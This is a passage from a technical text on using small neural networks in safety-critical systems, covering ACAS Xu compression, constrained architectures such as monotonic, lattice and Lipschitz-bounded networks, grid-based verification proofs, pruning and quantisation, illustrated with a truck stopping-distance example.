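But tables grow quickly with the number of inputs. A fourth input with 100 values would increase the truck's table to 400 megabytes, and a fifth to 40 gigabytes. When the table is too large for the machine to store, a compact network that approximates it becomes useful.

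The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers used an optimisation method to score five possible advisories in every situation: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) lists seven inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading, the two aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The table of scores needed hundreds of gigabytes. Even after the designers thinned it by a factor of 180, it had 120 million grid points and was too large for certified avionics, for which the paper suggests a target of less than 120 megabytes.

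Julian and colleagues first trained one large network to reproduce the scores. It was small enough but too slow, so they divided the table by vertical timing and previous advice and trained 45 small networks with five inputs each. Only one of them runs at a time.

| | Thinned-out table | One network | 45 small networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored numbers | 600 million | About 600,000 | About 11,000 each |
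| Storage | Over 2 GB | 2.4 MB | About 2 MB in total |
| Running time, relative to the table | 1 | 50 | 0.97 |

The large network's advice differed from the table's at about 2.4 million grid points, or 2.02 per cent. That figure does not measure whether the differences were dangerous. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network had fewer near mid-air collisions than the table, at 1.27 per 10,000 encounters against 1.55. The first set of small networks did worse than an updated table, at 1.85 against 1.47. One cause was a penalty that made the scores jump abruptly, which the networks reproduced badly. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and applied it afterwards in ordinary code. They also trained the networks to allow for the system's in-flight adjustments to the scores. The rate then fell to 1.45, about the same as the table's, although the system reversed its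 advice slightly more often.

Every difference between the network's advice and the table's is a fault if the table is the specification, but some differences are improvements if the specification is to avoid collisions. The researchers attribute these improvements to the network's smoother behaviour between grid points. Developers should choose the specification before training, or they will be tempted to pick whichever comparison favours the network.

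The engineers behind the system wrote properties that its networks should satisfy, such as never advising "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The 45 networks became a standard benchmark for proofs about neural networks. In the benchmark version, each network has 300 hidden units, according to *MUC-G4* (2025). *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) works out where each piece of advice is safe for a notional system, and reports thousands of cases in which the system's networks gave unsafe advice. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports a successful safety verification of two other notional systems, so unsafe advice is not inherent in using networks for this task.

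Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, take the table as the specification and correct the network wherever it disagrees. They run the network at every grid point of two simplified systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents, and store the right answer for each mismatch in a small lookup table. In operation, the program checks this lookup table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The best networks had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units and matched at least 97 per cent of the data. Together, the network and lookup table were almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for turns, and more than ten times smaller for climbs and descents.

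This method gives the right answer at every grid point even if the network is poor, because a poor network only needs a larger lookup table. It guarantees nothing between the grid points. Rounding each input to a grid value before it reaches the network could remedy this. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) lists this technique for simple systems that remain accurate enough with rounded inputs. An exhaustive comparison may also be much harder for the full ACAS X tables, which are up to 10,000 times larger than the ones in the study.

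Networks can also replace slow calculations. Gauffriau and colleagues used a network that stores only 17,088 numbers to approximate an aircraft simulation that needs too many computing resources to run in flight. The aircraft takes a certain action only if the simulated quantity is below a threshold, so overestimating that quantity only makes the aircraft act less often.

In a more recent case, Collins Aerospace used a compact network to replace a computationally intensive algorithm that recommends a cruising altitude. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the company and the FAA agreed how to show compliance and recorded the agreement in an *issue paper*, which the FAA uses for novel questions in individual projects. In Evans (2025), *Certifying the Future*, a Collins engineer explained that the function was not new and that the purpose was to test the route to certification. This is a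 useful precedent for replacing an algorithm with a network, but a limited one for safety functions, because the network only advises a pilot and has design assurance level D, which applies where a failure would have minor effects.

### Perception

All these networks replace something that already gives acceptable answers. Pedestrian detection has no such reference, because nobody has a table of every image that contains a pedestrian, or a slow but trustworthy detector. Cofer makes a similar distinction. If a network has a few well-defined numerical inputs and only saves memory or time, developers may be able to show that it has no unintended behaviour. Networks are good at perception, but it is also the hardest use to verify, because the networks are large and the requirements are difficult to state.

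Developers can write some exact requirements for images. One is *robustness*, which means that a small change to the image must cause only a small change in the output. But a network that never reports a pedestrian also meets this requirement. Robustness excludes one kind of error without defining the correct output, and developers still need that definition if they make the network smaller.

Changing the function can make it easier to specify. Because the warehouse robot's network only estimates distances, its developers can state a maximum error in metres. They still have to describe the scenes in which that limit holds, and a set of ranges like the truck's can't do that for camera images.

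## Choosing an architecture that guarantees a property by its structure

The truck's specification requires an estimate that never falls when speed, load or slope rises, and that stays between the reference distance D and half a metre above it. Ordinary training guarantees neither property. Developers can train a network and then try to prove both properties, or they can choose a *constrained architecture*, a network whose structure guarantees a property whatever weights it learns, so the guarantee still holds after retraining.

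No structure can guarantee that the estimate is correct, because the structure does not depend on how well the truck brakes. But with the right structure, a finite number of comparisons with the reference can support conclusions about every input in the operating domain.

### Small ReLU networks as a baseline

A plain ReLU network is *piecewise linear*, meaning it has one linear formula for each region of its input space (*Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates*, 2024). This structure guarantees only that the output has no sudden jumps.

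If the training data contain only slow stops, the second unit in the truck's two-unit network keeps its initial values. Suppose that unit's output weight was −1.5 instead of 1.5. With half a tonne on a 3 per cent slope, the estimated stopping distance would be unchanged up to 2.6 m/s, so tests at low speed would not reveal the error. Above that speed, the estimate would fall by 0.7 m for every extra metre per second. At 4 m/s it would be 0.9 m, but the truck needs 5.5 m to stop.

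A plain network is still a reasonable choice for a function with only a few inputs if the developers can check every region after training.

### Monotonic networks

In a *monotonic* network, raising an input never lowers the output. If no weight is negative and no unit's activation function ever decreases, raising an input cannot lower any total in the next layer. The same then holds for every later layer, including the output. To keep the weights from being negative, the training program can adjust an unrestricted number for each weight and use its square or absolute value as the weight.

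Increasing some inputs lowers the output. For example, more brake pressure shortens the stopping distance. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarises a method for networks that combine different types of input. The first layer has a separate setting for each input, which makes the output rise with that input, fall with it or vary freely, and all later layers use non-negative weights.

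The truck's original network is already monotonic, because all its weights are positive. Monotonicity also justifies the specification's precaution of adding 0.1 m/s to the speed reading to allow for sensor error. A higher reading can never shorten a monotonic network's estimate, although it could shorten the estimate from the faulty network above.

Rounding does not break the guarantee if the program adds numbers in a fixed sequence. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so each rounded multiplication and addition still preserves order.

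Some developers instead add a penalty to the training loss wherever the output falls as an input rises. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) calls this soft monotonicity. The penalty usually applies only at the training examples, so it would not have helped with the fast stops missing from the truck's training data.

The simplest monotonic design, a network with ReLU units and non-negative weights, can represent only *convex* functions, whose graphs never bend downwards. It could not follow the temperature of a motor that heats up quickly and then levels off. Older designs avoided this with S-shaped units such as tanh, but these can slow training, and they limit how high the output can go.

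Sartor and colleagues proved that neither compromise is necessary. If the layers alternate between max(0, z) and its mirror image min(0, z), a network with three hidden layers can fit any finite set of points that is consistent with a rising function. A network that uses only ReLU units can do the same if none of its weights is positive and it has an even number of layers. Each layer reverses the function's direction, so an even number of layers keeps it rising.

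Monotonic networks suit safety functions in which more of something is always worse, such as estimating a stopping distance or the time left before a tank overflows.

### A proof from the corners of a grid

The proof that Gauffriau and colleagues use to rule out underestimates works cell by cell. Divide the operating domain into box-shaped cells, and let a be the corner of a cell where every input is lowest and b the corner where every input is highest. If the network N and the reference f both rise with every input, then for any x in the cell

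N(x) ≥ N(a) ≥ f(b) ≥ f(x).

Monotonicity guarantees the outer inequalities, so the developer only has to check the middle one. Similarly, if N(b) is at most f(a) + 0.5, the estimate is at most half a metre too high anywhere in the cell.

One cell for the truck covers speeds from 2 to 2.04 m/s, loads from 0.5 to 0.51 tonnes and slopes from 3 to 3.05 per cent. The reference distance is 1.72 m at the lowest corner and 1.79 m at the highest. The network passes in this cell if its estimate is at least 1.79 m at the lowest corner and at most 2.22 m at the highest. With 100 divisions per input there are a million cells, and a computer that evaluates a million inputs a second can check them all in a few seconds.

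The cells cannot be much larger. Where speed, load and slope are all near their limits, D rises by 0.19 m across a single cell. The network has to start at least that far above D and then rises by about the same amount, which uses 0.38 m of the 0.5 m allowed. If each cell covered more than about 1.3 per cent of each input's range, a network as steep as D would exceed the 0.5 m.

Elsewhere the cells can be larger. Gauffriau and colleagues start with one box and keep halving it along every input until the reference changes little enough within each part. In a test with two inputs, this reduced the number of points from 22,500 to between 3,315 and 14,898, depending on the settings. In the worst case, the number of points still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. At a million evaluations a second, a grid with 101 points per input takes one second for three inputs, 12 days for six and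 more than 300 years for eight.

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) avoid this growth in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, though they ask a different question, which is whether a system that changes over time can ever enter an unsafe state. They train a monotonic network as a *barrier certificate*, a function that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones and proves the system never crosses between them. If the system itself is monotonic, and every state above an unsafe one is also unsafe, they need to check only the boundaries of finitely many cells. Under mild assumptions about the cells, the number of simulator runs grows only in proportion to the number of state variables, and they certified a traffic network with 1,000 of these variables.

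This method applies to yes-or-no questions, so it would not show that an estimate is accurate to half a metre. It also requires the system to be monotonic, which is usually assumed on physical grounds. The corner argument likewise requires the reference to be monotonic. For the truck, the formula for D shows that it is. For a slow simulation, somebody has to justify the assumption from the physics, because running the simulation at many points cannot prove it.

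### Lattice models

A *lattice model* is a table of outputs on a coarse grid, with interpolation between the entries. As *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015) explains, an input falls into a cell with 2ᴰ corners, where D is the number of inputs, and the model outputs a weighted average of the values at those corners. The model is monotonic if the table entries never decrease as any one input increases. This follows because the slope along any input is a weighted average of the differences between neighbouring entries, none of which is negative.

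Developers normally train the entries. For the truck they can calculate them from the reference formula, rounding up to the next centimetre:

| Speed | Empty, level | 1 tonne, level | Empty, 5 per cent slope | 1 tonne, 5 per cent slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.37 m | 1.82 m | 1.50 m | 2.23 m |
| 4 m/s | 4.07 m | 5.85 m | 4.59 m | 7.51 m |

At 2 m/s with half a tonne on a 3 per cent slope, interpolation gives 1.76 m, and the reference distance is 1.72 m. Interpolation never underestimates the reference distance within the operating domain, because the reference distance curves upwards as any one input rises, and a straight line between two points on such a curve lies on or above it. The largest overestimate is less than 0.43 m, so these twelve numbers meet all the numerical requirements in that domain.

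Each entry is a stopping distance that an engineer can compare with a brake test, unlike the weights in an ordinary network. The weakness is again the number of inputs. Even with two values for each input, a lattice needs 4,096 entries for 12 inputs and more than a million for 20. *Deep lattice networks* need fewer entries because they combine several small lattices in layers, but most of those entries are no longer distances that anyone could measure.

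### Input-convex networks

An *input-convex* network guarantees that its output is a convex function of its input, so the output halfway between two inputs is never higher than the average of the outputs at those inputs. Weights on the original inputs can have either sign, but weights between hidden units, and from hidden units to the output, cannot be negative. The guarantee holds because adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives a convex function, and so does applying ReLU to a convex function.

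A convex function reaches its maximum over a cell at one of the corners, so checking the eight corners of a three-input cell gives an upper limit for the whole cell. It does not give a lower limit, which matters more for a stopping distance.

The truck's reference is not quite convex when several inputs change together. On a 5 per cent slope, an empty truck at 4 m/s needs 4.59 m and a fully loaded one at 2.4 m/s needs 3.04 m, an average of 3.81 m. Halfway between these points, at 3.2 m/s with a half-tonne load, the truck needs 4.03 m, which is 0.22 m more than the average. A convex network that outputs at least 4.03 m at the halfway point must therefore be at least 0.22 m too high at one of the other two, which uses almost half the allowed error. The same limit applies to the simple monotonic design with ReLU units and non-negative weights.

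Convexity is more useful for a function that keeps a process within limits, such as a shutdown when some combination of pressure and temperature becomes dangerous. If the plant shuts down whenever a convex network's output exceeds a threshold, any state on a straight line between two accepted states is also accepted. Engineers have to be sure that these states in between are safe. A machine that runs safely at low and high speeds may resonate dangerously at speeds in between, and a convex network could not exclude only those speeds.

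### Lipschitz-bounded networks

The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change in its input. If a network's constant is known, it limits how much a small sensor error can change the output, even if the output does not rise consistently with any input.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual way to calculate an upper limit on the constant, which is to multiply the constants of the layers. ReLU never magnifies a change. If a change is measured by the largest change in any single input (the *maximum norm*), the constant of a linear layer is the largest sum of the weights into any one of its units, ignoring signs. With scaled inputs, the weights of the truck's first hidden unit are 4, 0.4 and 0.5, which add up to 4.9, and those of the second add up to 4.7. The output weights add up to 2.3. The constant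 is therefore at most 4.9 × 2.3 = 11.3 m, so the estimate changes by at most 0.113 m if every input moves by 1 per cent of its range. The true constant is 11.0 m.

The product can be much too high when weights have different signs. In the faulty network with the weight of −1.5, the two units partly cancel out, so the true constant is 3.9 m, but the product is 11.3 m. Over dozens of layers, this excess can make the result useless. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) notes that calculating the exact constant is NP-hard even for networks with two layers, which means no known method is fast for every such network.

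Developers can instead build each layer so that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, then multiply the final output by the constant they want. These designs usually measure changes by Euclidean distance, for which a linear layer's constant is its *spectral norm*, the most it can stretch any vector. One method divides the layer's weights by that norm. Another uses *orthogonal* layers, which only rotate or reflect a vector and so preserve its length. With orthogonal layers, the product of the layers' constants is much less likely to be far above the network's actual constant.

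A penalty during training does not guarantee the property here either. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* uses one and describes the resulting robustness as purely empirical. Making the penalty 100 times stronger reduced accuracy by 0.4 percentage points on handwritten digits, but by 11 and 46 points on two sets of colour photographs.

### A proof from sensitivity

Lipschitz constants provide another way to extend checks on a grid. With spacing h between grid points, every input is within h/2 of some grid point in each coordinate. Moving from that point changes the network's output by at most L_N × h/2 and the reference by at most L_f × h/2, where L_N and L_f are their constants in the maximum norm. The error therefore exceeds the error at the nearest grid point by at most

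(L_N + L_f) × h/2.

If L_N + L_f is 20 m and h is 0.01, this is 0.1 m. Three inputs require checking 101³ = 1,030,301 points.

The truck's own reference is steeper than that. At its steepest, D rises by 13.6 m per unit of scaled speed, 3.4 m per unit of load and 2.3 m per unit of slope, so L_f alone is 19.3 m. A network that follows D closely needs a similar constant, which brings the sum to about 40 m and the extra error to 0.2 m. To stay between 0 and 0.5 m too high everywhere, the estimate has to be between 0.2 and 0.3 m too high at every grid point. Halving the spacing widens this range to between 0.1 and 0.4 m, but requires 8.1 million checks. (If L_N is based on Euclidean distance, the developer must first multiply it by √3 for three inputs.)

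A low Lipschitz constant is not always safer. A network whose constant is limited to 11 m could not meet the specification. When all three inputs rise from 80 per cent of their limits to their full values, D increases by 3.1 m, but the network's estimate could increase by only 2.2 m. This 0.9 m shortfall exceeds the tolerance.

The program that calculates the constant also needs checking. The commonly used power method approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping it early gives a constant that is too low and a false guarantee. Brau and colleagues report that a formal verification project found exploitable flaws in one published certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier certified a model as robust on 98.42 per cent of test digits, although attacks within the supposedly safe distance could change the model's answers.

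This architecture suits functions, such as limiting a robot arm's speed, where the main concern is a noisy sensor or an abrupt command. It also works when no input consistently raises or lowers the output.

### Additive models

An *additive model* has a separate curve for each input and adds the results. This structure guarantees that changing one input has the same effect whatever the values of the others, because their terms stay the same. An engineer can therefore plot each curve and see everything the model does. If every curve rises, the model is also monotonic.

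A *Kolmogorov–Arnold network* (KAN) has a trainable curve on every connection instead of a single weight, and a single layer of it is an additive model. In *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) make the curves rise by setting each coefficient to the previous one plus a positive amount, and can then train the network in the ordinary way. With two or more layers, one can still plot each curve, but no single plot shows an input's whole effect on the output.

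The effect of load on the truck's stopping distance depends on speed. On a 5 per cent slope, a full load adds 2.9 m at 4 m/s and nothing when the truck is stationary. An additive model would have to add the same amount in both cases, so it could not keep its error within half a metre.

But the truck's deceleration is additive. It is 4.5/(1.5 + m) − 0.098s, where the first term depends only on the load and the second only on the slope. Developers could train an additive model on brake tests to estimate the deceleration, then calculate the distance with ordinary code. An engineer would check two curves instead of a million cells, and the error in the deceleration would be at most the sum of the errors in the two curves. Where the physics allows it, changing the model's output can be more effective than changing its architecture.

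### Binarised and logic-gate networks

Some networks reduce to a digital circuit. A *binarised network* limits its weights and the outputs of its hidden units to +1 and −1, so most of its arithmetic becomes comparing and counting bits. A *logic-gate network* has no weights after training, and each of its units is a gate, such as AND or XOR, with two input bits and one output bit.

Logic gates do not change gradually, so training needs a substitute. *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) explains that each unit starts as a mixture of all 16 possible two-input gates, with smooth formulas replacing the logic. For example, a AND b becomes a × b. Training adjusts the 16 proportions, and afterwards each unit keeps only the gate with the largest share. The finished circuit therefore differs from the trained network, so accuracy has to be measured on the circuit.

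The structure guarantees a finite set of inputs and exact logic with no rounding error. It does not guarantee that the output changes smoothly or in a consistent direction as an input increases, and changing one bit can alter the whole output. This matters little for a small function, because a computer can check every case. Seven bits for each of the truck's three inputs give 2²¹, or 2,097,152, patterns. If the program always rounds the readings up, the rounding adds less than 0.16 m to the reference distance. The check then only needs to show that the circuit's estimate is between 0 and 0.34 m too high for every pattern. Rounding the inputs allows the same exhaustive check for any other small network.

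With more inputs, developers need a tool that analyses the circuit. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) translate logic-gate networks into Boolean formulas and use a solver to check properties over all inputs. They found on five datasets that these networks were easier to verify than conventional ones and still predicted well. Logic-gate networks suit interlocks, where a few digital signals determine whether a machine may start.

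### Images, sequences and transformers

Neither grid argument works for images. Even a tiny greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels gives the network 784 inputs. If each pixel could only be black or white, the grid would still have 2⁷⁸⁴ points, or about 10²³⁶. Monotonicity doesn't help either, because making one pixel brighter does not consistently make it more or less likely that the image shows a pedestrian.

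A large convolutional network, the usual kind for images, can still have a Lipschitz constant of 1 by construction. If the winning class for an image then leads the next one by a margin M, no change to that image smaller than M/√2 in Euclidean distance can alter the answer. The √2 allows for one score falling while the other rises. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) applies this approach to a network that labels every pixel of an image. Such a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct, as Brau and colleagues stress.

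The guaranteed distances are also small. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained a network with two billion parameters on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. It classified 57.0 per cent of the test images correctly, and 41.2 per cent correctly with a guarantee at a distance of 36/255. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that distance changes each colour value by less than a tenth of one step on a 255-step brightness scale, and ordinary camera noise can exceed that.

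The output of a recurrent network depends on its history of inputs, so a grid would have to cover every possible history. Small changes can also build up over time. If each step can magnify a change by a factor of 1.1, a hundred steps can magnify it almost 14,000 times. The network is still monotonic if raising the new input or the stored state never lowers the result of any step. Raising any past reading then cannot lower the current output.

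The attention layers in *transformers*, the architecture behind large language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant over unlimited inputs, because they multiply the input by factors calculated from that same input. The simplest such function is x², whose slope, 2x, has no upper limit. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that real inputs have a limited size, which makes the constant finite, but it can still be far too large to be useful. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) surveys several attempts to redesign attention to have a small constant. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet certified a transformer at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks.

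Developers can use a large network and still get a useful guarantee if a small network makes the final decision. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) let a large model interpret images and instructions and pass a short list of numbers between −1 and 1 to a small network. The small network, which has two layers of 32 units, also receives direct readings from safety sensors, such as distances to obstacles, and it alone chooses the robot's action. The researchers look for sensor readings at which the action is safe whatever numbers the large model sends, so a mistake in the large model's perception cannot make the action unsafe at those readings. Their tool certifies these sets of readings with a stated probability rather than certainty, and a separate safeguard covers the rest. In simulation, the complete system had no safety violations.

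This works only if direct sensor readings are enough to define safety. A distance sensor can show that something is in the way, but not that a person is about to step out from behind a shelf.

### What the guarantees cost in accuracy

Requiring a model to be monotonic should reduce its performance only slightly when the true relationship is monotonic, because the constraint excludes only wrong answers. The best recent measurement is for boosted decision trees rather than neural networks. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) compared models with and without the constraint on five credit datasets. The constraint typically reduced AUC, which measures how well a model ranks borrowers who default above those who do not, by less than 0.2 per cent on large datasets and by 2 to 3 per cent on smaller ones with many constrained inputs.

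For neural networks, the comparisons are less informative. Krasnov and colleagues trained KANs on artificial monotonic functions. With two inputs, the median squared error was 0.01 with the monotonicity constraint and 0.02 without it. With six inputs, it was 0.05 with the constraint and 16,063 without it. An error that large means the unconstrained network failed completely, so the result is little guide to how a well-trained one would perform. Sartor and colleagues' method matched or beat other monotonic methods on five standard datasets, but they did not compare it with an unconstrained network.

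A comparison can also be unfair to the constrained model. In *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), two of the monotonic baselines combine ReLU with non-negative weights, so they can represent only convex functions. The proposed monotonic model uses tanh and does not have this limit. Developers should check whether a model is limited to convex functions before concluding that monotonicity itself made it worse.

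Lipschitz limits can be much more expensive, and the cost depends heavily on the network. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, compared both simple feedforward networks and transformers:

| Network and task | Limit on the Lipschitz constant | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network, small colour images | 7,619 (ordinary training) | 45% |
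| Feedforward network, small colour images | 15.2 | 45% |
| Transformer, predicting internet text | None | 39.4% |
| Transformer, predicting internet text | 10 | 21.2% |
| Transformer, predicting internet text | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.4% |

The feedforward network became 500 times less sensitive, by this measure, with no loss of accuracy, though its accuracy of 45 per cent is low for that task. The transformer lost almost half its accuracy under a strict limit, and the limit that restored its accuracy is too high to guarantee anything. The researchers found that this transformer's internal signals were far smaller than the worst case would allow, so it is probably much less sensitive than the limit of 10²⁶⁴, but a safety argument can rely only on a limit that somebody can prove.

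Large image networks also lose accuracy when constrained. Hu and colleagues report 57.0 per cent on ImageNet, while ordinary networks have exceeded 80 per cent for years. Their tables do not include an unconstrained network for direct comparison. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) attribute part of the difficulty to the accurate methods for limiting the Lipschitz constant during training, which require too much computation for large networks.

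### The architectures against the checklist

Three of the seven properties on the checklist (specifiable, deterministic and tolerant of faults) hardly depend on the choice of architecture, except that a recurrent network needs the same earlier inputs, as well as the same current ones, to give the same answer. The table compares the architectures on the other four properties.

A lattice is the best choice for the truck because every entry is a distance that an engineer can check. With five or six inputs, a monotonic network becomes more attractive, because a sufficiently accurate table may be too large to store, while the corner argument may still be practical. Developers can also combine constraints, for example by limiting the Lipschitz constant of a monotonic network.

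| Architecture | Guaranteed by structure | Traceable | Analysable | Bounded in time and memory | Testable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ReLU network | Piecewise linear output | Architecture only | Yes, if it has few regions | Yes | At single points, unless a further proof covers the gaps |
| Monotonic network | Direction of change | Required directions lead to the signs of weights | Yes, with few inputs | Yes | Corner checks cover every input |
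| Lattice model | Direction of change | Each entry is an output for known inputs | Yes, entry by entry | Yes, but size at least doubles with each input | Corner checks cover every input |
| Input-convex network | No rise above the average between two inputs | Required shape leads to the signs of weights | Upper limits only | Yes | Corner checks cover the upper limit |
| Lipschitz-bounded network | Maximum sensitivity | Required sensitivity leads to limits on layers | Yes with few inputs, locally for images | Yes | Grid checks cover every input if there are few |
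| Additive model | Separate effect of each input | Each curve belongs to one input | Yes, curve by curve | Yes | One input at a time, if the reference is additive too |
| Logic-gate network | Finite inputs and exact logic | Architecture only | Yes, with circuit tools | Yes | Every pattern, up to a few dozen bits |
| Recurrent network | Nothing, unless each step has a constraint | Architecture only | Rarely, because of the number of histories | Yes, for each step | Samples of histories |
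| Large convolutional network | Local stability, if Lipschitz-bounded | Architecture only | Not as a whole | Yes, for a fixed image size | Samples only |
| Transformer | Nothing useful in its standard form | Architecture only | Not as a whole | Yes, for a fixed input length | Samples only |

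## Making the network smaller and turning it into code

Even a monotonic network can have too many parameters to review, and the truck will run compiled code rather than the trained model. Developers can reduce a trained network by removing weights or units (*pruning*), storing its numbers in fewer bits (*quantisation*), or training a simpler model to imitate it (*distillation*). Each method produces a slightly different function, so the safety evidence has to come from the reduced network and ultimately from the compiled code.

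### The size of a 3-50-50-1 network

Suppose the truck's developers train a larger network with three inputs, two hidden layers of 50 ReLU units each, and one output. Each weight requires one multiplication per estimate, and each hidden unit has a bias, as does the output.

| Connections | Multiplications | Biases | Bytes, all parameters in 32 bits | Bytes, 8-bit weights and 32-bit biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
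| Inputs to first hidden layer | 150 | 50 | 800 | 350 |
| First to second hidden layer | 2,500 | 50 | 10,200 | 2,700 |
| Second hidden layer to output | 50 | 1 | 204 | 54 |
| Total | 2,700 | 101 | 11,204 | 3,104 |

The program also performs 2,700 additions and needs 400 bytes of working memory for the outputs of the two hidden layers. Even the 32-bit version fits in an ordinary microcontroller, so the main reason to shrink this network is to make it easier to analyse.

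### Pruning

Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues (2026) describe a common pruning procedure in *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks*. They train a network until it stops improving, set the quarter of its weights with the smallest absolute values to zero, and retrain the remaining weights from their current values. After eight rounds, about a tenth of the weights remain. A final round of training can recover some of the lost accuracy.

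Zeros in a table of weights save time or memory only if the program skips them, and then it has to store the positions of the nonzero weights. Removing whole units is simpler because the result is an ordinary, smaller network. If the developers remove half the units in each hidden layer of the 3-50-50-1 network, the number of multiplications falls from 2,700 to 725.

Pruning can also leave a unit with no incoming weights, so that its output is constant. If its bias is 0.3 and its output weight is 1.5, it always adds 0.45 to the next unit's input. The developers can add 0.45 to the next unit's bias instead and delete the constant unit without changing the network's function.

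Making a network smaller improves its analysability more than any other conventional property. Lastruccio and colleagues trained more than 1,000 networks with roughly 10,000 to 200,000 parameters and timed how long a solver took to find the exact minimum of each network's output. Finding the truck's worst underestimate would be a similar task. Pruning made the search 10 to 10,000 times faster, with the largest gains for the largest networks. The solver reached the two-hour limit on many of the larger unpruned networks. With a training method designed to empty whole units, the 200,000-parameter networks became solvable once 60 per cent of their units were removed. Simple unit pruning had to remove 80 per cent of the units, and pruning single weights had to remove 99 per cent of the weights.

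The speed-up has two main causes. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, so removing one halves the number of on-off combinations the solver might have to consider. The solver also calculates a range for each unit's total, and setting a weight to zero cannot widen that range if the other weights stay the same. Retraining could widen it again, but in these experiments the ranges still narrowed overall.

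The loss of accuracy from pruning depended on the network's shape. Before pruning, the average error on a test function with two inputs was below 2 per cent. Removing 99 per cent of the weights from a deep, narrow network with 10,000 parameters raised this error by as much as 70 percentage points, probably because pruning cut whole paths from input to output. Shallow, wide networks lost the least accuracy, and mild pruning made some small networks slightly more accurate. These errors are averages over 500 test points, so they don't show how large the worst error became.

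A weight's size is also a poor guide to what it does. In the truck's original two-unit network, the smallest weights are the two slope weights, both 0.1. Removing them makes the network ignore slopes, which shortens the estimate by 1.15 m when all three inputs are at their limits. If the inputs are scaled to run from 0 to 1, the smallest weight is instead the second unit's load weight, 0.2. The inputs' units of measurement therefore determine which input the network loses first.

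The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 also mentions removing units that are seldom active on clean data. This can remove hidden behaviour that an attacker planted during training, but it can also remove a unit that matters only in rare cases, such as the truck's second unit if the developers test only slow stops. TR 5469 generally favours discouraging large weights during training over pruning small ones afterwards.

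Pruning preserves monotonicity, because a weight of zero is still non-negative. But until retraining compensates, pruning a monotonic network can only lower its estimate, so the developers must check again for underestimates. Pruning can also make an orthogonal layer lose its guarantee. A layer with the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) preserves the length of any vector, but if the −0.8 becomes zero, the layer stretches some vectors by 12 per cent.

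Developers who keep the full network can still use a pruned copy to look for faults. *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* (2025) searched pruned copies of image classifiers for inputs that the originals would misclassify. In most cases this was faster than searching the originals. Developers can check whether a fault found this way is real by testing the input on the full network, but finding no faults in the copy does not prove that the full network has none.

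### Quantisation

Quantisation replaces each weight with a small integer. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) describes the steps. The developer chooses a step size s, divides each weight by s, rounds the result to the nearest integer, and clamps it to the available range, which is −128 to 127 for signed 8-bit integers. When the network runs, the program multiplies and adds integers, then rescales, rounds and clamps each hidden unit's output before passing it on.

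A smaller step size s reduces rounding error but can cause large weights to be clamped. With scaled inputs, the truck's two-unit network has a weight of 4 on the speed. If s is 1/16, that weight becomes exactly the integer 64, and the output weight of 0.8 becomes 13, which represents 0.8125. With every input at its limit and the biases unchanged, the estimate changes only from 5.87 m to 5.88 m. If s is 1/64, the weight of 4 would need the integer 256. Clamping reduces this to 127, which represents 1.98, and the estimate falls to 1.7 m.

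Integers help with determinism and with limits on memory. Integer addition is exact, so the order of the additions doesn't affect the result. The developers can also calculate the largest possible total in advance. The product of an 8-bit weight and an 8-bit unit output is at most 128 × 255 = 32,640, so fifty of them add up to at most 1,632,000. A total that large would overflow a signed 16-bit integer and, on many processors, wrap round to a wrong and possibly negative value, but a 32-bit integer has ample room. If nothing overflows, a monotonic network stays monotonic, because rounding and clamping both preserve order.

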